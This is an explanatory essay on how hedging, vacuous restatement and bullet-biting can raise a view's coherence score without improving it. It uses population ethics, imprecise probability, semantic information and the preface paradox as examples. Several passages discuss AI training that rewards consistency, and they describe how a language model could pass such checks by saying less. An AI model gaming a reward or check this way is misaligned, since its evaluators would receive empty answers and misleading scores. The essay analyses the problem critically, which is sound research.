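# Hedging, vacuity and bullet-biting as cheap routes to coherent philosophical views

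## What does it mean to reward a philosophical view for coherence?

A philosophical view is a set of claims about some general question, such as what makes an action right or when one outcome is better than another. People who assess such views reward coherence when they favor a view partly because its claims fit together. A referee who finds a contradiction in a paper will usually ask the author to remove it, and a student who removes one from an essay can expect a better mark. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can do something similar in training by giving a language model a higher score when its answers agree with one another, which makes such answers more frequent.

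An author, human or machine, can raise a view's coherence score without improving the view. One way is hedging, which means weakening, qualifying or withholding claims so that fewer of them can conflict. Another is to make a claim vacuous by restating it until it keeps the form of a thesis but excludes no relevant possibility. A third is to bite the bullet, which means keeping a theory by accepting a consequence that seems plainly false or absurd. Each of these has honest uses, but it is a "cheap" route to coherence when it raises the score without making the view better supported or more informative.

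### Basic terms

A set of claims is consistent if they can all be true together. "Seven is a prime number" and "Lima is the capital of Peru" are consistent, though neither gives any reason to believe the other. Coherence requires consistency plus some degree of mutual support or fit among the claims. "It rained last night" and "the street is wet this morning" cohere because each makes the other more likely. How to measure support is disputed, whereas consistency has a yes-or-no answer once the claims are stated precisely. A program meant to score coherence may therefore end up checking only consistency.

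The content of a claim is how much it rules out. "The train leaves at 9:04" has more content than "the train leaves in the morning". "The train leaves at 9:04 or it does not" is true in every possible case, so it has no content.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what someone wants, as when an assessor uses a consistency score in place of philosophical quality. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes it. Careful thinkers tend to contradict themselves less, so consistency and quality go together to some extent as long as nobody aims at the score. Once the score becomes the goal, an author has reason to make any change that raises it, and the easiest changes need not involve careful thinking.

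### Why philosophy has no answer key

Philosophers cannot confirm an answer the way a mathematician checks a proof line by line or a forecaster waits for the event. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith contrasts philosophy with other fields that are hard to test. Nobody can yet check a prediction about the next decade, or an argument that some future AI model will be harmless. But an assessor can grade shorter-term forecasts, or try similar arguments where less is at stake, and learn which methods work. In philosophy, and above all in ethics, there are no such results to learn from. One can observe that philosophers agree on a point, but this does not show that they were right to agree.

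Carlsmith, who works at the AI developer Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, raises this issue because he expects AI systems to face questions that humans cannot answer for them. In one of his examples, a system that can predict how a person will react to every possible wording has to decide which wordings are manipulative, and existing human practice gives little guidance. The system has to extend the concept of manipulation from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones, and he adds that the standards of consistency for such an extension can themselves be open to dispute. In another of his examples, whether it is inconsistent to forbid a medical experiment on people but allow it on pigs depends on whether the difference between people and pigs matters, which is itself disputed.

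Wei Dai (2024), in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, illustrated the same difficulty by comparing philosophy to drawing hands, which image generators of the time did badly, with too many fingers or two thumbs. He argued that philosophy shares the features that made hands hard, such as scarce good training data, but lacks the ones that made the problem tractable. Anyone can spot a bad hand, the anatomy is well understood, and developers can always take more photographs. In philosophy, good new examples are slow to produce, nobody has an explicit account of the principles involved, and it is not easy to tell how well the work is going. (Image generators have since become much better at hands, as he later noted.) A reader of the post distinguished two possibilities. Good philosophy may exist and people may be able to recognize it, in which case the work is to collect it, or people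 may be unable to reliably tell good from bad, in which case there is nothing to collect. Wei Dai gave some credence to both.

AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* argues that the main obstacle to automating philosophy is the lack of a working definition that would show whether a given attempt at it had succeeded or failed.

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) sets out the view of Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, that philosophy is not special. He considers it a science whose methods are no more distinctive than those of any other science, and thinks it advances through the small contributions of thousands of researchers. If so, AI systems that can do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy too. The post favours Wei Dai's opposing view, though without much confidence. In practice, as one reply notes, it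 is easy to get stuck in a wrong answer in philosophy, because contradictions show up less readily than in mathematics and observation does not expose the error. So even if Williamson is right about methods, anyone training a system on philosophy still has to find something to score.

### Consistency as a signal

Consistency looks like a good thing to reward because an assessor can check it without knowing the right answers. If two claims contradict each other, at least one is false, and the assessor can know this without knowing which. The same check works on any subject, and a machine can run it many times.

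There is also evidence that inconsistency carries information. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether the probability judgments of seven leading language models obey the law of total probability. For a hypothesis H and an event E, the law is

P(E) = P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H).

Suppose a model puts the chance that a patient has flu at 50 percent, the chance of fever with flu at 80 percent and the chance of fever without it at 20 percent. To be coherent, it must put the overall chance of fever at 50 percent, by the law of total probability. The models differed about 4.5-fold in how well they followed this law. Where incoherence persisted, it was specific to particular items, was unrelated to the length of the model's reasoning, and was a sign of error when compared with the truth. The last result is encouraging for anybody who wants to score consistency. However, it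 rests on questions with known answers, and although it supports treating incoherence as a sign of probable error, it doesn't show that coherent answers are probably true.

Some authors want to go beyond measurement and train on the signal. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each of them acceptable by the bettor's own probabilities, that together guarantee the bettor a loss; only incoherent probabilities allow one. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a version of this test both as a definition of understanding and as a training objective for language models. The post *automating consistency* describes a procedure closer to ordinary argument:

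1. Ask the model for true statements, and then for logical or empirical support for each.
2. Remove the context, and ask the model whether a supporting statement is true.
3. Ask separately whether that statement, if true, would support the original claim.
4. If either answer is no, subtract a heavy penalty from the score of the original output, and train the model toward higher scores.
5. Repeat the procedure on the supporting statements themselves.

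This goes somewhat beyond mere consistency, since step 3 requires support. But the model does all the judging itself, so an error it makes in every context is not penalized. A truism supported by another truism also avoids the penalty, and its overall score depends on how much the rest of the scoring favors informative claims.

How to score such work is a practical question, since Anthropic says its model leads some of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

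The most direct doubt about consistency as a training signal comes from a comment on LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and AI. The commenter considered several ways to train a system to do philosophy and concluded that rewarding answers for passing consistency checks amounts to rewarding a particular notion of plausibility, or how good an answer seems. The commenter did not think anyone could fully avoid this, since people do the same when they sift their own ideas. Another participant was more worried, arguing that people who start out confused can find several incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on the path they took, so a system that optimizes for plausibility may well not arrive at the truth. This participant thought it would be better to train the system in some other way, have independent grounds for trusting it, and reserve plausibility as a test for errors.

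That distinction between a test and a target matters for consistency. Finding a contradiction is informative when someone built the view for other reasons, but if they built it to pass a consistency check, passing may show only that they found a way to pass. A hopeful reply is that each stricter check rules out some of the many bad ways to answer a question, until being right is perhaps the easiest way left to pass. The strength of that reply depends on what other kinds of answer still pass.

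In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog is fairly optimistic, giving roughly 60 percent odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He points out that humans already know things they cannot verify, such as that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished. But he allows that reasoning might only make a thinker more coherent, in which case a thinker with wrong starting points would become internally consistent and stay wrong. An ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might meet every formal standard equally well and still disagree about what to do.

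He reports one proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, to build several AIs with different rules for forming beliefs, see which rules do best on questions with checkable answers, and then trust those rules on philosophy. He concedes that rules that work well on checkable questions may work poorly on philosophical ones. A reader of the newsletter of Forethought, the research organization that published the piece, raised a related question about what method would decide which philosophical answers count as "right".

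### The four population claims

An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox shows how hedging, vacuity and bullet-biting work. It compares three possible populations. The figures below are illustrative, and a welfare level above zero means a life worth living.

| Population | Who lives in it | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at level 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
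| A+ | the same 100 at level 10, and 100 more at level 2 | 1,200 | 6 |
| B | 200 people at level 7 | 1,400 | 7 |

Four claims about these populations each have something going for them:

1. A+ is at least as good as A. It differs from A only by extra people whose lives are worth living, and nobody in A is worse off for their existence.
2. B is better than A+. It has as many people, a higher total and a higher average, and it is equal.
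3. Betterness is transitive. In the form needed here: if X is better than Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is better than Z.
4. B is not better than A. Everyone in A has an excellent life, and no one in B does.

The four claims cannot all be true. Claim 2 implies that B is better than A+, and claim 1 implies that A+ is at least as good as A. It follows by claim 3 that B is better than A, which claim 4 denies. Any three of the claims are consistent, so the contradiction shows that at least one is false, but not which one.

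**Suspending judgment.** The simplest hedge is to stop asserting one of the claims, say claim 1, and keep the rest. A program that only checks for contradictions among asserted claims will then find none. But claims 2, 3 and 4 together entail that claim 1 is false, so an author who really has no opinion on claim 1 must withdraw a second claim as well. Suppose that is claim 4. That leaves the claims that B is better than A+ and that betterness is transitive, which don't settle whether A or B is better, the question that made the puzzle interesting. Withdrawing all four claims would avoid any inconsistency but leave no view at all. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) identifies the same loophole in tests of logical reasoning. Such tests often check negation consistency, the requirement that a model should not affirm both that some premises entail a statement and that they entail its negation.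 A model that never commits to either always passes, which the paper calls "vacuous coherence".

**Rereading "better".** Here the author keeps all four sentences but takes "better" to mean "better in some respect". The claims become: (1) in some respect A+ is at least as good as A, since its total is higher; (2) in some respect B is better than A+; (3) within any single respect, betterness is transitive; and (4) in some respect B is not better than A, since its average is lower. These claims don't contradict each other, because the respects can differ from claim to claim. If claim 4 instead meant "there is no respect in which B is better than A", it would be false, since B has the higher total. As reread, the claims are compatible with every overall ranking of A and B, so they don't help anyone choose between them.

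**Accepting that B is better.** The bullet-biter drops claim 4 and keeps the other three, which imply that B is better than A. The same reasoning can then be repeated. If we add 200 people at level 1 to B, the total rises from 1,600 to 1,800. A population of 400 people, all at level 4.5, has the same total and is equal, so it too is better than B. Each further round doubles the population and lowers the common level to a little over half of what it was. After enough rounds, the author has to say that some enormous population whose members have lives barely worth living is better than A. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. The view that accepts it is consistent and, unlike the hedged and reread versions, has plenty of content, since it ranks all of these populations and many others. A check for empty claims would therefore not catch this move. The fault may be that the author gave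 up claim 4 only because it conflicted with the other three.

An author might instead reject claim 1 because of an argument about what makes a life worth creating. Suppose the argument supports what population ethicists call a critical level, a threshold above zero that a new life's welfare must exceed to make the world better. If the threshold is 5, each person counts for their welfare minus 5, so A scores 500, A+ scores 200 and B scores 400. Claims 2, 3 and 4 are then true, and claim 1 is false.

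This view passes a consistency check, as the others do. Unlike the others, it rests on a case for a threshold that does not depend on the puzzle, and it commits its author to verdicts about populations nobody had mentioned. Some of those verdicts are uncomfortable. Adding ten people at level 2 changes the score by −30, while adding one person in torment at level −10 changes it by only −15, so the theory ranks adding the tormented person as the lesser evil. Its defender has to answer for that, though impossibility theorems in population ethics suggest that every rival theory will also have uncomfortable implications. If the defender's only argument for a threshold of 5 is that it puts A, B and A+ in the desired order, the revision deserves no more credit than the others.

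## Why does saying less make a view easier to keep consistent?

The author who suspended judgment about the population claims removed the contradiction without learning anything about welfare. Suspending judgment can do this on any topic, because claims are consistent as long as they are all true in at least one possible case.

Every subset of a consistent set of claims is consistent. If a set is consistent, there is a possible case in which all its claims are true, and the claims in any subset are true in that case too.

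Replacing a claim with something it entails never creates a contradiction. Suppose A belongs to a consistent set of claims and entails B. Then there is some case in which every claim in the set is true. B is also true in that case, because A entails it, so the set is still consistent when B replaces A.

Adding a claim to a consistent view, or strengthening one already in it, can create a contradiction. Deleting or weakening a claim cannot, so an author who cares only about passing a consistency check is safer saying less.

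A claim that sounds more cautious is not always logically weaker, though. "B is better than A, but only in some respects" sounds more cautious than "B is better than A", but does not follow from it, and contradicts "B is better than A in every respect". Deleting a claim from a consistent view leaves the view consistent, but can still make it less coherent if the claim supported others. How much less coherent depends on the numerical measure used.

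### Counting the ways to pass

An author can accept, reject (assert the negation of) or suspend judgment on each of the four population claims, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 patterns. If the only logical link among the claims is that they cannot all be true, then only the pattern that accepts all four fails a consistency test, and the other 80 pass.

| Original claims accepted | Patterns | Patterns that pass |
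|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 1 | 32 | 32 |
| 0 | 16 | 16 |

Only 8 of the 80 passing patterns keep three of the original claims, and the average one keeps 1.3. An author who picked a pattern at random would pass almost 99 percent of the time.

The supposition holds if some populations are not comparable in value. If every two populations must be comparable, one more pattern is inconsistent, in which the author accepts claim 3 and rejects the other three. Rejecting claim 1 puts A above A+, and rejecting claim 4 puts B above A. By transitivity B is above A+, which the author has denied by rejecting claim 2.

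In 65 of the 80 passing patterns, the author rejects at least one claim, which is saying something, so not all the patterns are hedges. In the other 15, the author accepts some claims, or none, and stays silent on the rest.

A stricter test would also require authors to accept what their claims entail. This would rule out the four patterns in which an author accepts three claims and suspends judgment on the other, leaving 76. Suspending judgment on every claim would still pass.

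### Softer claims

Omission is the simplest form of hedging and probably the easiest to spot, since anyone who remembers the question can see that it wasn't answered. Other forms replace the claim with a sentence that asserts less.

One of them is disjunction. An author can replace claims 1 and 4 with "claim 1 or claim 4 is true", which follows from either claim. This disjunction is consistent with claims 2 and 3 taken together, and it retains more than deleting both claims would, because it still rules out both being false.

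Words such as "might" weaken a claim even more. "Claim 1 might be true" requires only that claim 1 be true in some possible case, and the same goes for the other three claims. The cases can differ, so the four "might" statements are all true together even though the four claims are not. In ordinary conversation, "might" often suggests more strongly that the claim deserves to be taken seriously, and a reader may understand it that way when the author would defend only the bare possibility. "In some sense" has a similar effect, as in the rereading of "better".

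An author can also keep all four claims and lower the confidence in each. At most three of them can be true together, so the expected number of true claims, which is the sum of the four probabilities, is at most 3. An author who is 90 percent sure of each claim is therefore incoherent, because the probabilities add up to 3.6, but one who is 75 percent sure of each is exactly at the limit. With 100 claims that cannot all be true, an author can coherently be 99 percent sure of each. This hedge is mild, because the author still thinks each claim is probably true and someone who has to make a decision can still use the probabilities.

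### Intervals that never move

Some authors give a range of probabilities, such as 40 to 60 percent, instead of a single one. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence. The statistician Peter Walley produced its best-developed theory, which Miranda explains for newcomers in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*.

Walley starts from bets. A gamble f pays an amount that depends on an uncertain outcome. A person's lower prevision for f, written P(f), is roughly the highest price at which the person is willing to buy it, and the upper prevision is roughly the lowest price at which the person is willing to sell it. If the two prices always coincide, the person has ordinary probabilities. For a suitable range of gambles, buying prices are coherent if they satisfy three conditions:

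1. P(f) is at least the worst payoff of f.
2. Multiplying every payoff by a positive number multiplies P(f) by the same number.
3. P(f + g) is at least P(f) + P(g).

Suppose someone will pay for any gamble only what it is certain to return, so P(f) is always the worst payoff of f. Condition 1 holds exactly. Condition 2 holds because scaling a gamble scales its worst payoff. Condition 3 holds because the worst payoff of a combined gamble is at least the sum of the two gambles' worst payoffs, and is higher if they do badly in different cases. This assessment is called vacuous. It gives a probability interval from 0 to 1 for any event that might or might not happen, and it is as coherent as any other assessment in the theory.

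Miranda's running example is a game-show contestant, Jack, who draws a ball from an urn. One prize pays 10,000 euros for green, 5,000 for red and nothing for black. Another pays nothing for green, 5,000 for red and 9,000 for black. Jack first offers 5,000 for the first prize and 5,500 for the second. He would be paying 10,500 euros for a pair that never pays more than 10,000, so he is certain to lose money. He can fix this by cutting the second offer to 4,000. A contestant with vacuous prices would have avoided the loss from the start, because he would offer only the least he could receive, which is nothing for either prize by itself and 9,000 for the pair.

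Walley's coherence does rule out some hedges. Suppose Jack will buy the first prize for 5,000 but won't sell the second for less than 6,000. Selling the second prize for 5,000 would leave him at least as well off, whatever the color, as the purchase he has already agreed to, so his prices are incoherent even though no combination of these bets is certain to lose money. He resembles the author who accepts three of the population claims and professes no opinion on the fourth. Jack can repair his prices by lowering the selling price, as his other commitments require, or by backing away from some of those commitments. Quaeghebeur proposes a general method of the second kind, which lowers incoherent buying prices until they are coherent.

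Walley himself argued that coherence may be too weak to capture all of rationality. Miranda accordingly separates internal rationality (whether a person's assessments fit one another) from external rationality (whether they fit the evidence).

Evidence does not narrow a vacuous assessment. In the earlier flu example, 80 percent of flu patients and 20 percent of other people have a fever. If a doctor puts the chance of flu between 40 and 60 percent and then finds a fever, applying Bayes's rule to both ends of the interval gives roughly 73 to 86 percent. A colleague who starts at 0 to 100 percent stays there, because a probability of 0 or 1 does not change whatever the symptoms are. Lecture notes from NC State University (2022) give the general result that the updating rule is coherent, but a vacuous starting point leads to a vacuous conclusion.

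This objection applies only to the widest intervals. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, treats protection from sure loss and the ability to learn from relevant evidence as separate demands on rational belief. He argues that belief inertia, the failure to learn from such evidence, does not affect a large class of imprecise credences.

### Measuring what a claim rules out

If weakening a claim never creates a contradiction, an assessor who wants to discourage cheap weakening needs a measure of what the author gave up. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, defined one. They identified the content of a statement with the set of possible cases it excludes, and measured it by

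cont(A) = 1 − P(A),

where P(A) is the probability of A before any evidence comes in.

Their example is a census of three people, each of whom is male or female and young or old, which makes 64 possible results. The statement "The first person is a young male and the second is a young female" excludes 60 of them. If every result has the same weight, the statement's content is 60/64, or about 0.94. "The first person is female" excludes half of the results, so its content is 0.5. "The first person is male or young, or the second is female or young, or the third is female or old" excludes only one result, so its content is about 0.02. A tautology excludes nothing and has a content of 0.

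If A entails B, then B never has more content than A, and "A or C" never has more content than A alone. So the steps that are always safe for consistency never add content, and they usually reduce it. Karl Popper had made a related point in the 1930s when he argued that the more a scientific theory forbids, the more informative it is about the world and the less probable it is, so scientists who want informative theories can't also aim for the most probable ones.

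Content alone is no better a goal than consistency alone. A contradiction excludes every case, so its content score is 1, the maximum. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this, remarking that a self-contradictory sentence "is too informative to be true". An assessor has to want both truth and content, and the philosopher Isaac Levi later proposed a way to trade one off against the other.

The measure can be applied to the population claims. There are 16 combinations of true and false for four claims, and 15 remain after removing the impossible one in which all are true. Giving the 15 equal weight produces these scores:

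| What the author asserts | Combinations left open | Content |
|---|---|---|
| All four claims | 0 | 1.00 |
| Claims 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Claims 2 and 3, and "claim 1 or claim 4" | 2 | 0.87 |
| Claims 2 and 3 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Claim 3 | 7 | 0.53 |
| "Each of the four claims might be true" | 15 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 15 | 0.00 |

The equal weights are arbitrary, but no other choice of weights could reverse the order of the rows, because each row leaves open everything that the row above it leaves open.

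Such a measure is difficult to use on philosophy. Carnap and Bar-Hillel acknowledged that "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information on their account, because it is true in every case. Their account assumes an ideal recipient who already knows all of logic and mathematics. Many philosophical claims resemble the multiplication. If betterness is transitive, it is presumably transitive in every possible case, and the ideal recipient would learn nothing from claim 3. Actual readers want to know which of the answers still under discussion a claim rules out. The definition of vacuity therefore refers to *relevant* possibilities, which somebody has to list before anyone can measure content. An author who also writes the list can leave off the answers that would make the view look empty, or add silly ones that it easily excludes.

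### Retreating to a truism

A vacuous claim is more useful to its author if readers take it for a bolder one. In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, Shackel calls a slightly ambiguous statement a "Troll's Truism" if it has a trivial true reading and an exciting false one. His example is the claim that anything constructed could be constructed differently. This is trivially true if the things constructed are people's beliefs and the meanings of their words, but exciting and false if they are truth and the world itself, which would then be arbitrary. Readers come away with the exciting version, and the author falls back on the trivial one when somebody objects.

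Shackel calls the general pattern a Motte and Bailey Doctrine, after a type of medieval castle. The castle's owners live in the bailey, pleasant land behind a ditch that is hard to hold against a serious attack. During a raid they withdraw to the motte, a stone tower on a mound that is dank but easy to defend, and they come out again afterward. Likewise, a philosopher may assert a bold doctrine, defend only a dull one under criticism and return to the bold one when the critic has left.

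Redefining a word can produce the same retreat. Shackel quotes Michel Foucault's striking statements about the politics of truth, then his remark that "truth" is to be understood as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel substitutes this definition for the word "truth" in the earlier statements, they become rather ordinary remarks about institutions. Shackel argues that if Foucault was offering a theory of truth rather than a new meaning for the word, the theory is false, because it makes a belief true if society manufactured it in the right way. On that theory, the sun would have gone around the earth when society had manufactured the belief that it did.

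Shackel is openly scornful of his targets and admits that he doesn't have time to defend his diagnosis of postmodernism as a whole, so his paper is more useful as an account of the retreat than as a verdict on a movement. He also claims that diagnosing a doctrine this way is "invariably fatal" to it. *A Motte and Bailey Ambiguity* (2016) objects that obscurities in his account complicate such stronger claims. Some caution does seem right. The diagnosis establishes that an author's arguments for the dull claim are not arguments for the bold one, but the bold claim may still be true, and somebody else may have a good argument for it.

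The population example has a simple version of this. An author writes in the introduction that B is better than A, then explains in a later footnote that "better" means "better in some respect". A program that applies the footnote throughout will find no contradiction, but most readers will remember the introduction. Ordinary hedging removes the bold claim, whereas here the author gives it up only while someone is checking.

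### Tests for emptiness

The most direct test is to ask what the claim excludes. *Antony Flew on Religious Language* recounts how Flew, a British philosopher, asked religious believers what event they would count as disproving God's existence or love. He concluded that if nothing could, "God exists" no longer asserts anything. Peped's *Extract 1* reprints the passage in which Flew describes how a claim can reach that point, by "a thousand qualifications". A single qualification can leave much of the original claim intact, as in Flew's example of H. G. Wells's invisible man, who cannot be seen but is otherwise like other men. The danger is that the author keeps qualifying the claim and doesn't notice when nothing is left.

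Flew asked what events would count against a claim, but events seldom settle a question in ethics or metaphysics. In those fields we can instead ask the author to name a verdict about some case, or a rival principle, that is incompatible with the claim. "B is better than A in some respect" does badly on this test because it fits every overall ranking of A and B. The view with a critical level of 5 does better, since it is incompatible with the judgment that adding people at level 2 is an improvement.

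Another test is to ask which further questions the claim answers. Someone who accepts that B is better can say whether a policy that leads to A is preferable to one that leads to B, and so can the defender of a critical level, but the author who suspended judgment and the one who reinterpreted "better" cannot. Someone other than the author should choose the questions, because an author can pick ones that the view already answers.

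Shackel's treatment of Foucault suggests a third test, which is to replace a redefined word with the author's full definition wherever it appears and see which conclusions are still interesting. This works well on redefinitions because nobody has to guess what the author really meant, but it doesn't help when the author has simply left something out.

### Admitting error

These tests measure how much a view's author claims, but not whether the author was right to claim so little. Sometimes the honest course is to claim less, or even to claim something that makes the view inconsistent.

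*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) gives the classic case. A writer has checked every statement in her new book and believes each one. Readers found mistakes in all her earlier books, so she says in the preface that this one surely contains mistakes too. Each statement is reasonable, and so is the preface. But if every statement in the book is true, the preface is false, so she knowingly holds beliefs that cannot all be true. Makinson also applies this to philosophers, for whom it is rash to say that all their present philosophical views are correct but sensible to say that some will turn out to be wrong.

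A probability calculation shows how the writer can be nearly certain of each statement in her book and also nearly certain that the book contains a mistake. Suppose the book has 300 statements, each 99 percent likely to be true, and that errors in them are independent. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent, so the chance of at least one mistake is about 95 percent.

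Makinson tentatively answered that each of the writer's beliefs is rational but the set of them is not. He noted the unwelcome implication that she would have to change her beliefs to have a rational set. Jacquette (2008), in *Logic of the preface paradox*, resists the idea that believing a contradictory set can be rational, and argues that there is a simple way to avoid the inconsistency.

Whoever is right, the case is a problem for anyone who scores consistency. A strict checker would mark the book as inconsistent because of its preface. The easiest fix is to delete the preface, which improves the score but makes the book less honest. The writer could instead put "probably" before each of her 300 statements, which is more candid but tedious, and hides the difference between the statements she checked twice and those she took from memory. A better checker would let her attach a probability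 to each statement and would not penalize her general admission of error.

Visible inconsistencies can also be useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, such riddles gradually lead philosophers to correct deep errors about knowledge or related ideas such as justification and evidence. An author who quickly removes every conflict by weakening claims loses that prompt to correct deeper errors.

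### Avoiding error and gaining truth

Many disagreements about hedging rest on a disagreement about what a thinker should want. The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Princeton University's *The Will to Believe* points out that he treated this as a moral question about what it is permissible to believe. On his principle, suspending judgment is the right response whenever the evidence is insufficient.

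In *The Will To Believe*, a lecture from the 1890s, the American philosopher and psychologist William James replied to Clifford that "know the truth" and "avoid error" are two separate commandments. A person can avoid false beliefs by believing nothing, but gains no truth that way. James compares Clifford's advice to a general telling his soldiers that it is better to stay out of battle forever than to risk a single wound.

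James allowed more suspension of judgment than this comparison suggests. He thought it wise wherever nothing forces a choice, which in his view covers nearly all scientific questions. He made an exception for what he called genuine options, where both answers are real possibilities for the person, the stakes are high and the person cannot avoid choosing. If the evidence cannot settle such a question, leaving it open carries the same risk of missing the truth as answering it. He thought moral questions cannot wait for proof.

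Critics worry that this permits wishful thinking, and James's argument gives no reason to accept any particular claim about populations. That worry doesn't undermine his distinction between the two commandments. Checking only for contradictions applies part of Clifford's rule and none of James's. It can catch some errors, but an author gets no credit for risking a claim that turns out to be true.

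Whether a philosophical question is forced depends on who is asking. An author writing about A and B can leave the matter open for decades, but a government whose policies affect how many people will be born has to choose a policy, since doing nothing is also a choice. The government can act on probabilities without anyone believing an answer outright, so hedging by lowering confidence is often compatible with action in a way that silence is not.

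### The case for suspending judgment in philosophy

Clifford's advice may usually be right in philosophy. Frances, in *The Epistemic Consequences of Paradox*, notes that surveys show philosophers disagreeing on almost every substantive question, very unlike scientists. He describes how philosophers give up on proofs, then on showing that a solution is true, and end by concluding that a view "has such-and-such going for it". He presents this as what happens to reflective people who discover that there are always good objections they cannot answer, though it can look like a series of easy hedges.

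According to the usual argument from disagreement, experts should be less confident in a conclusion when others who are equally informed and careful have studied the same arguments and reached the opposite one. At least one side must be wrong, and an expert seldom has independent grounds for thinking it is the other side.

Frances bases his own argument on old paradoxes rather than on who disagrees with whom, and he lists every possible way out of them. In the sorites paradox, anyone with less than 1 dollar is poor, and one more dollar never seems to stop a poor person from being poor, yet a person with nearly a trillion dollars is not poor. The possible ways out are that one of these claims is false, the words shift in meaning along the way, elementary logic is wrong, or some contradictions are true. Frances argues that each way out is wildly counterintuitive, but that one of them must be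 correct. Philosophers can therefore be sure that something very implausible is true, without knowing what. He concludes that wise philosophers will suspend judgment on an enormous number of claims once they see how unreliable their sense of the obvious is.

The list of ways out is a provable disjunction, so it has no content by Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure. But it is hardly a truism, since most people who thought all the original claims were obvious did not expect that one of the items on the list had to be true. Similarly, an author who reports only that one of the four population claims must be false has told readers something, though not whether A or B is better.

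Philosophers also disagree about when disagreement calls for suspending judgment, which is a difficulty for such arguments. Frances appears to apply his argument to his own view, since he writes that he suspects his central thesis is true but "certainly" does not believe it. Another reply, which he attributes to many philosophers, is that a common-sense claim may deserve more confidence than the premises of any clever argument against it. That reply is strongest for claims that hardly anyone would doubt outside philosophy, so it helps less with claim 1, which people do doubt.

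If disagreement is a good reason to suspend judgment on one claim, it is a good reason to do so on every equally disputed claim. Population ethicists dispute claims 1 and 4, and some of them reject claim 3. An author who cites expert disagreement to justify giving up claim 1, but still asserts equally disputed claims that cause no contradiction, is probably responding to the contradiction rather than the disagreement. We can expect a sincere doubter to doubt the convenient claims too, and to say roughly how strong those doubts are and which argument or case would change them.

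## When is accepting an absurd consequence a cheap move, and when is it honest?

A hedger resolves a conflict by saying less, while a bullet-biter keeps the premises and asserts the seemingly absurd conclusion. "Bite the bullet" can also mean accepting the results of a hard practical choice (Vladimir_Nesov and PeerInfinity, 2010, *Bite The Bullet*), but the cases here concern beliefs.

The post *A Policy for Biting Bullets* uses the familiar example of a surgeon who could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five others. A very simple utilitarianism, on which the right act is whichever does the most good, implies that the surgeon should do it, and a utilitarian who bites the bullet accepts this. The post also raises the obvious worry that if philosophers may bite bullets whenever they like, no objection can ever count against a theory.

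### One argument, two readings

A valid argument is one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. Someone who finds the conclusion absurd can treat the argument as a reason to accept that conclusion or to reject a premise.

The standard example is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, which many philosophers once held. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published apparent counterexamples. In a later case of the same kind, a person sees a dog that looks exactly like a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, out of sight behind a hill. The belief is true and justified, but to most philosophers it doesn't seem to be knowledge. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* sets out the argument in three steps: if the theory is true, the person knows; the person does not know; so the theory is false. A defender can accept the first step but argue that the theory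 is true, so the person does know. Both arguments are valid, and each side can hold a consistent view.

Likewise, population claims 1, 2 and 3 entail that B is better than A, so either we have learned that B is better or at least one of the claims is false.

Both readings can be stated in terms of probability, and coherence doesn't settle which is right. A coherent person's doubt about the conclusion of a valid argument can't be greater than the sum of her doubts about the premises. If she is 90 percent sure of each of the first three claims, her doubts add up to 30 percent, so she must be at least 70 percent sure that B is better than A. If she is instead 95 percent sure that it isn't, her doubts about the three premises must add up to at least 95 percent, or about 32 percent each if she spreads them evenly.

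*A Policy for Biting Bullets* looks for a rule for when to accept an argument's absurd consequence, and considers accepting it when the argument is stronger than the intuition against it. But the strength of a valid philosophical argument seems to come from the intuitions behind its premises. If so, the rule amounts to siding with the stronger intuitions, which doesn't help in the cases where people need a rule, when the intuitions are evenly balanced.

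### Coherent eccentrics

A person can accept every consequence of a theory, end up with a consistent view, and still have no good reason to hold it. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue for something close to this in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). Reflective equilibrium is the method of adjusting judgments and principles to one another until they fit. Kelly and McGrath imagine someone who confidently judges that people are morally required to kill at random now and then, and who still holds that judgment after applying the method correctly.

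Careful people can be wrong, but Kelly and McGrath think the belief is unreasonable as well as false, and that flawless use of the method did nothing to make it reasonable. The method therefore needs starting judgments that already have something in their favor, such as being justified. But then those judgments deserve much of the credit for a good result.

One reply is that reflective equilibrium rules out some horrific moral codes. John Rawls, who named the method, told people to set aside judgments they make while upset or frightened. A moral code that kept everyone frightened would make the method unusable, so anyone who thinks people ought to use it has a reason to reject that code. But this is a weak safeguard, because a code that allowed occasional random killing would presumably leave most people calm enough to reflect most of the time.

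Other examples concern aims. Allan Gibbard's "ideally coherent Caligula" seeks only to maximize the suffering of others and makes no mistakes of fact or logic. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday.

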